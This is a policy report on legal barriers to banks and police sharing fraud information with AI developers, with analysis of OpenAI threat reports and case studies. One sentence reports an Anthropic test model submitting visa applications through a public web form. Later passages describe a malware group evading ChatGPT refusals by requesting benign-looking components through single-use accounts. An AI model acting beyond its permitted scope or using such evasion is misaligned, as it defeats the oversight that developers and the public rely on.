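Before Carol's bank could help a chatbot company tell a scammer from a victim, the bank's lawyers would want to know what it may disclose. American law stops banks from disclosing some things, though fewer than a fraud team might assume. The bigger difficulty is that the laws protecting people who share information mainly cover sharing with other banks, sharing with the government, or sharing information about computer attacks. Someone who writes to a developer about a romance scam may be acting lawfully and still have no protection if a customer sues, so a cautious lawyer could easily advise against it.

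### Secret reports and the facts behind them

Carol's bank may have had to report her transfers to the government. The federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on transactions of at least $5,000 if it suspects that they involve illegal funds, or if they are out of character for the customer and it can find no reasonable explanation. The bank must normally send the report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) within 30 days.

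Bank staff may not disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal its existence. If someone subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. Officials who receive the report may disclose it only where their duties under the bank secrecy laws require that. A detective who learns from a report that a scammer used AI-generated photographs therefore can't simply forward the page to the image generator's developer.

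The ban doesn't cover "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents", provided nobody involved in the transaction learns that the bank reported it. Carol's bank could therefore tell a developer that a man using a certain email address had sent AI-generated pictures to a customer and received $38,000 from her, but not that it had filed a report. If the bank contacted developers only about cases it had reported, each message would reveal that a report existed. It could avoid this by choosing cases on some other basis, such as whether the customer still had the pictures.

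Under the rule, a bank may not send the report itself to a developer, but it may send the facts, subject to ordinary customer privacy law. However, the same regulation protects banks from liability mainly when they report possible crimes to the government, so it would probably not cover an email to a developer.

### The bank-to-bank safe harbor

Banks have much clearer permission to share information with each other. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 counterterrorism law, protects them from lawsuits over what they share. It was long unclear how far this protection covered ordinary fraud, and FinCEN issued guidance in June 2026 to settle this. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains that a suspicion of fraud is now enough. A bank doesn't have to identify laundered money first, and it can share in real time.

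The guidance would cover much of the information a developer wants. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's examples of what banks may share include IP addresses, logins from distant places and several accounts with the same identifying details. An IP address that a scammer used to log in to a bank might also appear in a chatbot company's records.

However, a model developer can't take part, because the safe harbor covers only financial institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programs, and associations of them, according to eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*. A foreign bank can take part if it meets the definition. An association's members must all be financial institutions, so a group that admitted OpenAI or Anthropic would not qualify as an association. Some technology companies run payment services that might qualify, but the staff who investigate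 model misuse usually work elsewhere in the company.

The rule also lets a bank use information from another bank only to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to open an account or make a payment, or to comply with the regulations. Forwarding a scammer's IP address so that a developer can ban his chatbot account doesn't clearly fit any of these purposes.

Suppose Carol's bank gets Daniel's phone number from Carol and his IP address from a second bank under section 314(b). Carol's bank has a fairly good case for sending the developer the phone number, but a poor one for sending the IP address. Its fraud team would have to track where each detail came from. As banks share more with each other, more of what they know about scammers could be subject to that section's limits on sharing.

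### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Priya, the investigator at the Oregon credit union, has a better legal position. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the "2015 Act") allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with the federal government or with each other, and protects them from liability when they do. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* permits this sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The 2015 Act also exempts it from antitrust law, so a developer that received Priya's prompt could warn its competitors unless she had restricted further sharing.

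An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as malicious software, a security flaw or a way of defeating a security control. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of malware that a company found on its own network. Priya's malicious program should qualify, including the prompt and API key inside it. Before sending it, she would have to remove any personal information she knew was unrelated to the threat. She can leave in the key because it helps identify the attack, but she should remove the name of an employee whose files happened to be on the same server.

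Local police can use the same permission, because the Act treats state and local governments as "non-Federal entities" along with companies. But Carol's detective would have trouble using it for her report. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. Daniel lied to Carol on a dating site that worked normally, and she logged in to her own bank account and sent the money herself, so it's hard to describe the crime as an attack on a computer system.

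The definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, so using a chatbot for a scam against its maker's policy doesn't by itself count as one.

The Act protects, or probably protects, reports of some other frauds. It covers methods of getting legitimate users to defeat a security control unwittingly, which clearly includes a phishing message that tricks an employee into giving up a password. It probably also covers a cloned voice that gets past a bank's voice check. If an offender used the same tool to imitate a grandson and ask for bail money, the Act would probably not apply. A voice-cloning company might want both reports equally, but a bank's lawyer could approve only the one about the voice check with much confidence.

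According to the federal guidance, sharing outside the 2015 Act isn't automatically unlawful. It lacks the Act's authorization and protections, though other laws may provide some. The Act therefore permits Priya's report, but whether Carol's is lawful depends on other laws.

### Short extensions and an uncertain future

Congress has kept the 2015 Act going through short extensions since its original term ended in September 2025. The Act first lapsed for more than six weeks, and Congress then restored it until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it to September, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Another stopgap extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In November,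 DiMolfetta reported that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the protections through 2035 (*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

People disagree about how much the uncertainty matters. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that letting the law expire would cut threat information sharing by perhaps "80 to 90 percent". But Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, had not seen "too much change" by October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Both could be right, because the staffer was predicting the effect of expiry and Daniel was describing a period when the law was mostly in force. Daniel thought, though, that the uncertainty might have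 discouraged organizations from starting to share. That could affect developers more than banks, which have had sharing groups for decades.

Companies are also unsure how the Act applies to AI. CNAS notes that the government's guidance, updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI. Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. He still wants Congress to update them, for instance to include distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model heavily and trains a competing model on the answers. That change would help developers protect their products, but it wouldn't make it easier for a bank to tell them about a romance scam.

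While the 2015 Act remains in force, the credit union can still share the malware under it. This partly makes up for the liability protections missing from ANCHOR-CI, the new council for infrastructure companies. But the Act covers only indicators and defensive measures, so it might not protect a frank discussion of how the credit union's staff missed the break-in for a month. That discussion could be just as useful to other companies.

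### What police can safely reveal

Police may have good reasons to wait even when the law lets them share information. If the detective sends Daniel's email address to a developer and the developer bans the account that afternoon, the scammers will learn that somebody has noticed them. They might wipe their phones and move the money before investigators can trace it. The developer could instead save the account's records and postpone the ban, but the scammers could keep using the account to write to new victims. The police and the developer would have to agree on how long to wait.

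Describing the method carries less risk of alerting suspects. A developer that learns how scammers introduce a fake investment can improve a filter for all its users, and the scammers cannot tell which case prompted the change. But if only one gang uses a trick, suddenly blocking that trick could alert them almost as clearly as a ban.

Europol works through national police forces. Its original 2016 rules, which Europol's *Private Parties and Private Persons* reproduces, tightly limited what it could do with personal data that came directly from a company. If Europol couldn't tell which country's authorities were responsible, it could use the data only to identify them. It then had to forward the data to them immediately and delete its own copy, unless they sent the data back within four months.

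These rules concern information that companies send to Europol, so they would affect a developer that reported a scammer's email address, but they don't require Europol to send the developer anything in return. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022) changed the rules on Europol's cooperation with private parties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in June, would replace Europol's founding law. Legislators who want Europol's knowledge of AI-enabled crime to reach developers could write that into the new law, starting with descriptions of methods, which needn't contain personal data.

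### Duties to find and report incidents

Banks and police have no general duty to tell developers about AI-enabled crime under any of the rules above. Newer AI laws impose duties on the developers instead.

The European Union has come closest to making developers look for outside evidence. Its AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, so companies may meet the Act's requirements another way. The Act's obligations for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

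Commitment 9 of the code requires signatories to track serious incidents involving their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that this includes monitoring outside sources, such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also give users and other third parties clear channels for reporting incidents. Police count as third parties, so a German detective with a serious case should be able to report it through these channels. She has no duty to report it, because only the developers have signed the code.

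The developer then reports to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on how severe the incident is. It sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

The reports have to cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. A developer often can't establish these from its own records. OpenAI, for example, could read the Cambodian scammers' messages but couldn't verify what anyone had lost. The reporting duty therefore gives a developer a practical reason to contact the police or a bank, though it doesn't oblige either to reply. Speed also matters, because act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes evidence about incidents as "often dispersed, ephemeral,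 and easily lost".

Much ordinary fraud may never trigger the duty, which covers only serious incidents. If a scam used three companies' tools, one victim's loss might not meet the threshold for any of them. Ten thousand similar losses would together be a disaster, but perhaps no one would connect them.

California's SB 53 depends less on outside evidence. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under both requirements, information goes from the developer to others. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

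Under the White House's reporting mandate of October 9, 2026, information also comes from AI companies. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The White House's AI task force then announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays a report by Axios. The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

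The duty to "remedy" could lead to a change in a safeguard, but a developer can only disclose an incident it knows about. Anthropic knew about the visa case because it was testing its own model. If a stranger uses a model to defraud a pensioner, the developer may never learn of it, and the mandate doesn't require the police to tell the developer.

| Rule | Does it forbid, permit or require information to reach a developer? | Main direction |
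|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of suspicious activity reports | Forbids sending the report, but not the facts behind it | Bank to Treasury and police |
| Section 314(b) | Doesn't protect sending facts to a developer, and limits the use of facts from other banks | Bank to bank |
| 2015 Act | Permits and protects it for cyber threats, but probably not for most romance fraud | Between companies, and between companies and government |
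| Europol's 2016 rules on data from companies | Don't require it | Company to Europol to national police |
| EU code, Commitment 9 | Requires signatories to look for incidents and accept reports, but doesn't require police to send any | Outside sources to developer, then developer to authorities |
| SB 53 | Doesn't require it | Developer to the public and the state |
| White House mandate | Doesn't require it | Developer to federal government |

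The June 2026 executive order, which creates the clearinghouse for software flaws, also invites developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Officials could use that time to try methods on the models that prosecutors have seen in real hacking cases, and developers could fix any problems found before release. But the order makes the government's tests of hacking ability classified, which could limit how much detail developers receive.

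### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

A developer could promise more than the law requires, and its safety framework would be a natural place to explain how it works with the authorities. Under SB 53, such a promise might become enforceable, which could make companies more careful about promising anything specific.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. On risk governance, which includes transparency, the median was 20%, and a company with all the best practices would score 75%.

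Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions in these documents, which makes the documents hard to rely on. If a company promised to share information with authorities "as appropriate", a police force couldn't tell whether its own report would get an answer, and would have trouble showing later that the company had broken its promise.

Most frameworks also leave out the kind of harm Carol suffered. They concentrate on predefined categories of catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they didn't already know about. Reports from police and banks would be one way to find such risks, because a fraud team might notice a new use of voice cloning months before anyone at the developer thought to test for it.

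These scores measure only what companies have written, so a developer with a vague framework may still have an excellent misuse team that answers police emails quickly. Romance fraud might also belong in a different policy, since it isn't usually considered a catastrophic risk. Still, a detective would learn little from most of the frameworks about what to expect from a developer.

### Warrants and lawsuits

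Developers sometimes receive information because a legal process has forced someone to supply it. A developer can incidentally learn from a warrant which account police are interested in, and perhaps what crime they are investigating, but warrants are not designed to improve safeguards. The team that answers them may not be the one that investigates misuse, and a court may order the company to keep the request secret.

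A developer can learn much more from a lawsuit. If Carol sued the company whose generator made Daniel's photographs, her lawyers would have to explain what happened and would probably submit the pictures and the messages that came with them. The company's engineers could then study the whole scam, including the parts that took place on a dating site. The bank's suspicious activity report would stay secret, but Carol could supply her own account statements.

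Suing is a slow and expensive way to tell a developer about a problem. Carol would need to know which company to sue, and she might wait years for a result. Once she had sued, the company's lawyers might tell staff not to discuss the case with her or the police. A company that expects lawsuits may also prefer not to collect reports of harm, because each one could later be used to show that it knew about a problem. Under the EU's rules, reporting a serious incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should reduce that fear. However, act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

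### The case for keeping them apart

Some of the gaps in the law protect people. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, often in more detail than they would tell a friend. If police could informally ask a developer to look into a customer, they could prompt a search of those conversations without showing a judge any evidence. Even if the developer handed nothing over, it would have read the conversations because the police asked.

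In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and courts can apply it to a private company that searches on the government's behalf. A very close partnership between a developer and the police could therefore endanger prosecutions as well as privacy, because a judge might decide that the developer had acted for the police and throw out the evidence. This gives both developers and prosecutors a reason to limit how closely they work together.

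Another worry is that police could pressure companies to restrict speech. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act because he wants it to include a free speech amendment. Paul told Roll Call the amendment would make it illegal for the government to try to restrict speech by sending the FBI to social media companies and threatening them. He doesn't have romance fraud in mind, but companies find it hard to refuse a police request to ban an account, and a channel built for reporting scammers could later carry requests about protesters or journalists. The person who lost the account might never learn that the police were involved.

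Privacy advocates made a related objection when Congress passed the 2015 Act, arguing that it let companies share too much with the government. CNAS thinks a decade of practice has "done much to put those concerns to rest". That may be true of malware and IP addresses, but chatbot conversations are far more personal, so the Act's record offers only modest reassurance about sharing them.

Developers can learn a great deal without any personal data. A detective could write that scammers claim to work on an oil platform, send a voice message in the second week, ask the victim to keep the relationship secret, and mention money only after the victim has agreed to meet. She wouldn't need to name Carol or Daniel, and no developer would have to look into anyone's account for her. The description would help every company that received it. Most of the legal obstacles in this section would disappear,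 though the secrecy rules would still apply to any suspicious activity report she had read.

Sharing method-level signals still carries some risk. Carol's real messages are very private, so a detective should paraphrase them or ask Carol before including them. The developer may also use the description to scan all its users' conversations, and an imprecise filter could flag people who really are in love with an engineer on an oil platform.

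The reply also doesn't help with account-level signals, which depend on personal data. If Daniel's operator is writing to 40 other people, the developer needs the operator's email address or phone number to find the account. The 2015 Act suggests limits that could work here. It restricts what kinds of information people may share and for what purpose, and requires them to remove unrelated personal details. Police could send only the contact details that the scammer used on the victim. The developer could then check the account against its own rules and decide whether to ban it, and police would still need a warrant to get the conversations.

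## Developers' own reports: where their leads come from

If police and banks already send developers useful information about offenders, the developers' threat reports might show some trace of it. OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks it had disrupted. It describes offenders in detail, including how a scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places, but it explains much less often why it started looking at those accounts.

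### Where eleven investigations began

The table below covers the crime cases in four OpenAI reports, published in June 2025, October 2025, February 2026 and July 2026. A crime case is a chapter about a scam, a hacking operation or a scheme to get jobs under false identities. The table leaves out propaganda campaigns, surveillance projects and apparent attempts to recruit intelligence sources. Each chapter counts as one case even if it describes several networks. This mainly affects the count for October 2025, when OpenAI put scam networks from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria into a single chapter.

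A lead's origin counts as stated only if OpenAI wrote that a particular detection system, company or other source led it to the activity. Overlap with others' published research isn't enough, because OpenAI could have noticed the overlap after it started investigating.

| Report | Crime cases | Own monitoring | Another company | Security firm or press | Police or CERT | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
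| June 2025 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| October 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| February 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| July 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

OpenAI didn't credit police or a CERT with any of the eleven cases. But it gave an origin for only two of them, so this is weak evidence that it rarely or never hears from police. If half of all its leads came from police and it chose at random which origins to mention, there would still be a 25% chance that neither of the two was a police lead. If police supplied one lead in ten, the chance would be 81%.

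OpenAI's choice of which sources to credit presumably isn't random either. Thanking another company in public is easy and may encourage it to send more leads, whereas police may prefer not to be mentioned.

The table also covers only OpenAI, and other developers may find their cases differently. Google owns Mandiant, an incident response firm. If a Mandiant analyst found evidence that an intruder had used Gemini, they could tell a colleague at Google without the information leaving the company. OpenAI has no comparable business, so I expect it to depend more on outsiders for information about what happened to the victim.

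### The Poipet network

The clearest outside lead is WhatsApp's tip about the Cambodian romance and investment scam network. OpenAI thinks the network probably operated in or around Poipet, a city with a reputation for scam compounds.

The network's workers posed as romantic partners before bringing up cryptocurrency or gold, offered fake gambling bonuses, and pretended to be police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make images of forged passports and legal notices. Judging by their messages, they may have contacted hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

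Each company probably had evidence that the other lacked. WhatsApp knows which phone numbers send messages and gets complaints from recipients, but it can't normally read encrypted conversations. OpenAI had the workers' drafts and translations. It also had records that seemed to come from inside the compound, including lists of workers' debts and fines, adverts for "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals, and discussions of escape attempts. Police investigating human trafficking would probably want those records. OpenAI shared some indicators with "relevant authorities".

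OpenAI doesn't describe what WhatsApp sent. Carol's detective could have supplied an equally good lead if it was a phone number, but not if it was an analysis of hundreds of linked accounts. The new Threat Disruption Center could perhaps supply that kind of analysis.

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also supplied leads in at least two propaganda cases. In one, OpenAI banned accounts that wrote posts on both sides of American arguments about tariffs. In the other, it banned an account that wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites.

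OpenAI has also sent information to Meta. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) mentions that each company had shared information about scammers that "contributed to further investigation and enforcement". They were exchanging information well before both signed the Industry Accord in March 2026. Their teams seem to have an established contact, which a detective in Ohio doesn't have with either company.

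### A text message to an investigator

OpenAI got some of its evidence by luck. In a case it called "Wrong Number", a scam network texted job offers in 2025 to what looked like a random set of British mobile numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

The text directed people to WhatsApp, where someone passed them on to a "mentor" on Telegram. The work was trivial, such as liking social media posts. The supposed employers offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. Some targets received a small payment to build trust, or saw how much they had "earned". They then had to pay a deposit of up to several hundred dollars to unlock larger rewards.

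OpenAI doesn't say whether the text started the investigation, so the table lists the case as "not stated". Either way, the text showed investigators the victim's side of a scam, and they could see the scammers' side in ChatGPT. The first WhatsApp message apparently didn't come from OpenAI's models, so without the text on the investigator's phone, the company might not have known how the conversations began.

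OpenAI combined this outside evidence with its own records to divide the scam into three stages: the "ping" (the first contact), the "zing" (making the target excited or afraid) and the "sting" (taking the money). Each of the three later reports describes scams using the same stages. Although OpenAI's access to the outside evidence depended on whom the scammers happened to text, this is the best example in the four reports of evidence from the people targeted improving a developer's understanding of a criminal method.

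Within months, another network, also probably in Cambodia, texted American numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. This time the text led to a WhatsApp group where about six people seemed to be discussing investments. One posed as an expert, and the others played investors with varying confidence and experience. OpenAI could see that the scammers had used ChatGPT to translate the entire discussion from Chinese in one block. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

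Fraud teams and police see this kind of evidence every day, and more of it than OpenAI's investigators did. An investigator who plays along with a scam presumably stops before sending money. Carol made four transfers, so her phone holds everything "Daniel" wrote to get the second, third and fourth.

### Public warnings and published research

Police can also reach developers by publishing what they know. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a network that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for scam victims. One of its websites imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and anyone who clicked "file a complaint" reached a Telegram account run by an impersonator. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public alerts about the scam.

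OpenAI cites the FBI's alert but doesn't explain whether the alert prompted the investigation or OpenAI found it later. If the alert did prompt the investigation, police knowledge reached a developer without a sharing agreement or a membership fee. A public alert also avoids many of the legal problems of private sharing, and every developer can read it. But scammers can read it too, so police are likely to leave out the details that would best identify an account.

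Security firms publish more technical detail. Two of the three hacking cases that OpenAI published in October 2025 overlapped with their research. In the first, a group of Korean-language accounts shared indicators with a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea that Trellix had described. In the second, a group of Chinese-language accounts overlapped with hackers that Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. The email address that tied one of OpenAI's accounts to phishing came from this second case. Volexity published its findings in the same month as OpenAI, so the two companies may well have been in touch beforehand.

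A more generous coding rule would credit the leads for both hacking cases to security firms, for the fake law firms to the FBI, and for "Wrong Number" to the investigator's phone. Five of the eleven cases would still have no known origin, but outsiders would account for five of the other six and so look far more important than OpenAI's own monitoring. The choice of rule makes a big difference because OpenAI rarely states how a case began. It could do so in one sentence per case, such as "we began after reading a public alert", without revealing anything an offender could use.

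### What OpenAI did with the information

OpenAI banned accounts in all eleven cases. In at least seven, it also shared information or worked with other companies. For example, it got a code-hosting company to take down a collection of malicious files. It mentions sharing information with authorities in two of those seven cases, which involved the Poipet network and a group of fake job applicants whose behaviour resembled North Korean schemes.

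None of the eleven accounts describes a specific change to a model or a filter, let alone one prompted by an outside lead. The closest is OpenAI's statement in the Poipet case that it "took steps to make it harder for these actors to regain access". That could mean that the company built a better detector for scam scripts or that it blocked some phone numbers.

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safety teams use information from disrupted hacking operations to improve detection, model policies and "model behavior". I see no reason to doubt this, and a detective's report could eventually affect a safeguard this way. But OpenAI gives no example, so nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens or how much difference it makes.

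Vagueness has an advantage, because an offender who knows what a filter looks for can evade it. The company could avoid this problem by describing changes a year after making them, or by publishing only the number of safeguards it changed after outside reports.

A change to the model also wouldn't have prevented much of this misuse. The Russian-speaking malware operation, for instance, had already got around ChatGPT's refusals by asking for components that could have honest uses. The scammers mostly wanted simple help such as translation, and refusing to translate affectionate messages between strangers would inconvenience many more couples than criminals. Banning the account may well be a better response here than adding a new refusal.

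### Referrals to police

Information does travel in the opposite direction, from developers to police. OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter, a little over two a day. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the announcement also included new limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons.

According to Rijo, OpenAI claimed that the referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots", but didn't say which countries or agencies received them or how many led to arrests. It supported the claim with links to two news reports, one of them about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet.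 His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies.

The Brazilian case shows that information about one user can pass from a developer through the FBI to a foreign government. A Brazilian fraud detective could in principle send information to the developer through the same contacts. But the theft of $38,000 usually doesn't justify as much effort as the threat of a murder, and the FBI might not want to forward thousands of reports of romance scams.

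A direct comparison between the 200 referrals and the zero police leads in the table would be unfair, because the zero comes from eleven cases that OpenAI selected for publication. But the referrals show that OpenAI has staff who talk to police regularly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also lists law enforcement experts among the people whose advice guides the company's work on violence and other harm. Police knowledge can therefore influence OpenAI's safeguards through general advice, even if police never report a particular crime to the company.

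OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. It hasn't listed the figures it will include. The report would be a good place to publish how many tips OpenAI received from police and how many of them led to a ban, alongside the number of referrals it made.

### Police requests for data

Police contact with developers is most visible when police request a user's records. The number of requests to OpenAI has grown quickly. The table draws on OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, the equivalent report for late 2025, and the company's *Trust & transparency* page for 2026.

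| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total rose elevenfold between the first period and the last. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309 requests, including only one of the ten emergency requests. In the same six months, Anthropic received two requests for content and 20 for other data. It also received seven requests to preserve records that police may need later.

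A developer's misuse investigators would probably like to know which accounts police ask about, but it isn't clear whether anyone tells them. The published counts of police requests don't show how often a request led to a review or a ban. OpenAI's (2025) rules for police requests cover access to evidence, not the safety of the model.

Automatically banning an account after every police request would be a mistake. The account may belong to a victim or a witness, and a ban could alert a suspect. Many requests also concern crimes that the offender didn't use the model to commit. If a murder suspect had asked ChatGPT how to get blood out of a carpet, the question might help detectives, but OpenAI would learn very little from it about misuse.

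Human review would avoid most of these problems, if police agreed to it. The companies already collect some of what a reviewer would need. In an older version of its *Law enforcement requests* page, Anthropic asked officers to describe the legal inquiry, give the type of matter and name a contact person. If companies also asked whether the suspect used the model to commit the offence, reviewers could identify the requests worth passing to the misuse team. Officers could also say whether the company should wait before acting.

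### Can good monitoring replace outside reports?

A developer with good monitoring might not need many reports from police or incident responders. It can search its own records at any time, whereas a police report may arrive months after the crime. It can also catch offenders before they have any victims, when police would have nothing to report.

The one case that OpenAI credits to its own monitoring supports this view. A Russian-speaking hacker was building malware and hiding it in a copy of a popular video game tool. The hacker opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. OpenAI's system for detecting hacking found the accounts in what looked like the early stages of the operation. Some samples of the malware had appeared online, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread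 widely, so an incident responder might not have come across it for months.

Some offenders also make little effort to hide. In the fake dating agency case, OpenAI found users who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

Monitoring works on a scale that police reports can't match. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months, when government requests for content and other data covered at most 63 accounts (Anthropic, 2026). These bans are for all kinds of violations, which can include using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The eightfold rise could reflect better detection, more users or a wave of automated sign-ups. The ban totals don't measure how many of the banned users were criminals, or how many criminals Anthropic missed.

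Developers may even receive reports directly from victims. People paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT and ask whether they are genuine, which OpenAI believes happens millions of times a month. OpenAI found such questions about every scam operation in its October 2025 report, so its investigators had evidently connected some of them to particular networks. If Carol had asked ChatGPT about Daniel's oil platform, OpenAI might have had both her question and his drafts. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. I would treat that ratio with caution, because scammers have reason to make their requests look innocent, and any that OpenAI didn't recognise would make the ratio too high.

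The main weakness of internal monitoring is that much criminal use looks ordinary. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that could be harmless or criminal depending on the context. It looks for patterns of behaviour to tell them apart, but the context is often on a dating site, in a bank's records or on a victim's phone. A fraud team that knows an email address belongs to a scammer can quickly settle a case that the developer's investigator might not be able to settle from a hundred translated messages. That information can also protect honest users, because a developer that has to guess will sometimes ban the wrong person.

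The Poipet case is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that monitoring is enough. The network may have had hundreds of targets, and its users openly kept records of workers' debts and discussed people trying to escape, but OpenAI began its investigation because of WhatsApp. OpenAI's own systems may already have flagged some of the accounts, or might have found them a few weeks later, but a few weeks matter when scammers are talking to hundreds of people.

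A developer also can't find out how much it misses from its own records alone, because it needs offenders whom somebody else has identified. Suppose police gave OpenAI the contact details of 200 people convicted of online fraud, and 50 of them had ChatGPT accounts while they were running scams. If OpenAI had already banned 45 of the 50 for fraud, police would have little reason to send it more names. If it had banned only ten, its investigators could read whatever records remained of the other 40 and work out why nobody had noticed them.

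## Cases followed from the crime to the developer's response

After the attacker in the February 2026 Tumbler Ridge killings in Canada was publicly named, OpenAI used the name to find the attacker's second ChatGPT account. It had banned the first account eight months before the killings, but its system for catching banned users who open new accounts had missed the second.

Enough is known about this case and four others to follow them from the harm to the developer. The useful questions about each are who noticed that AI was involved, how and how quickly the developer found out, what happened to the account, whether a safeguard changed, and whether the people who supplied the information heard back.

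### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that an automated system had flagged the first account for human review (O'Leary, 2026). She said OpenAI didn't tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", but that it would refer the same account to them under its newer criteria.

The letter doesn't establish that the attacker used ChatGPT to prepare the attack, so this may not count as AI-enabled crime. The case still shows how information from outside the company can lead it to an account. Investigators didn't have to work out which AI products the attacker had used, because OpenAI could search its own records for the name. When OpenAI found the second account, it gave the details to the police.

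The attacker was dead by then, so closing the account could not prevent anything, but the discovery was evidence of a gap in OpenAI's system for catching returning users. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system. Her promise is the most direct link in any of the five cases between an outside fact and a particular safeguard, but she did not say how often the system misses people.

Political pressure probably explains some of the other promises. Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa two days before the letter. The Logic quotes the justice minister, Sean Fraser, as saying that the government would make changes if they didn't come "very quickly". OpenAI then agreed to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police and to periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to flag violence. The contacts are meant for referrals from OpenAI to the police, but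 they would also give a Canadian officer who wanted to report something to OpenAI a better idea of whom to ask.

It is less clear that the attack led OpenAI to adopt more flexible criteria for referrals, because the company may have done so before the Tumbler Ridge attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer.

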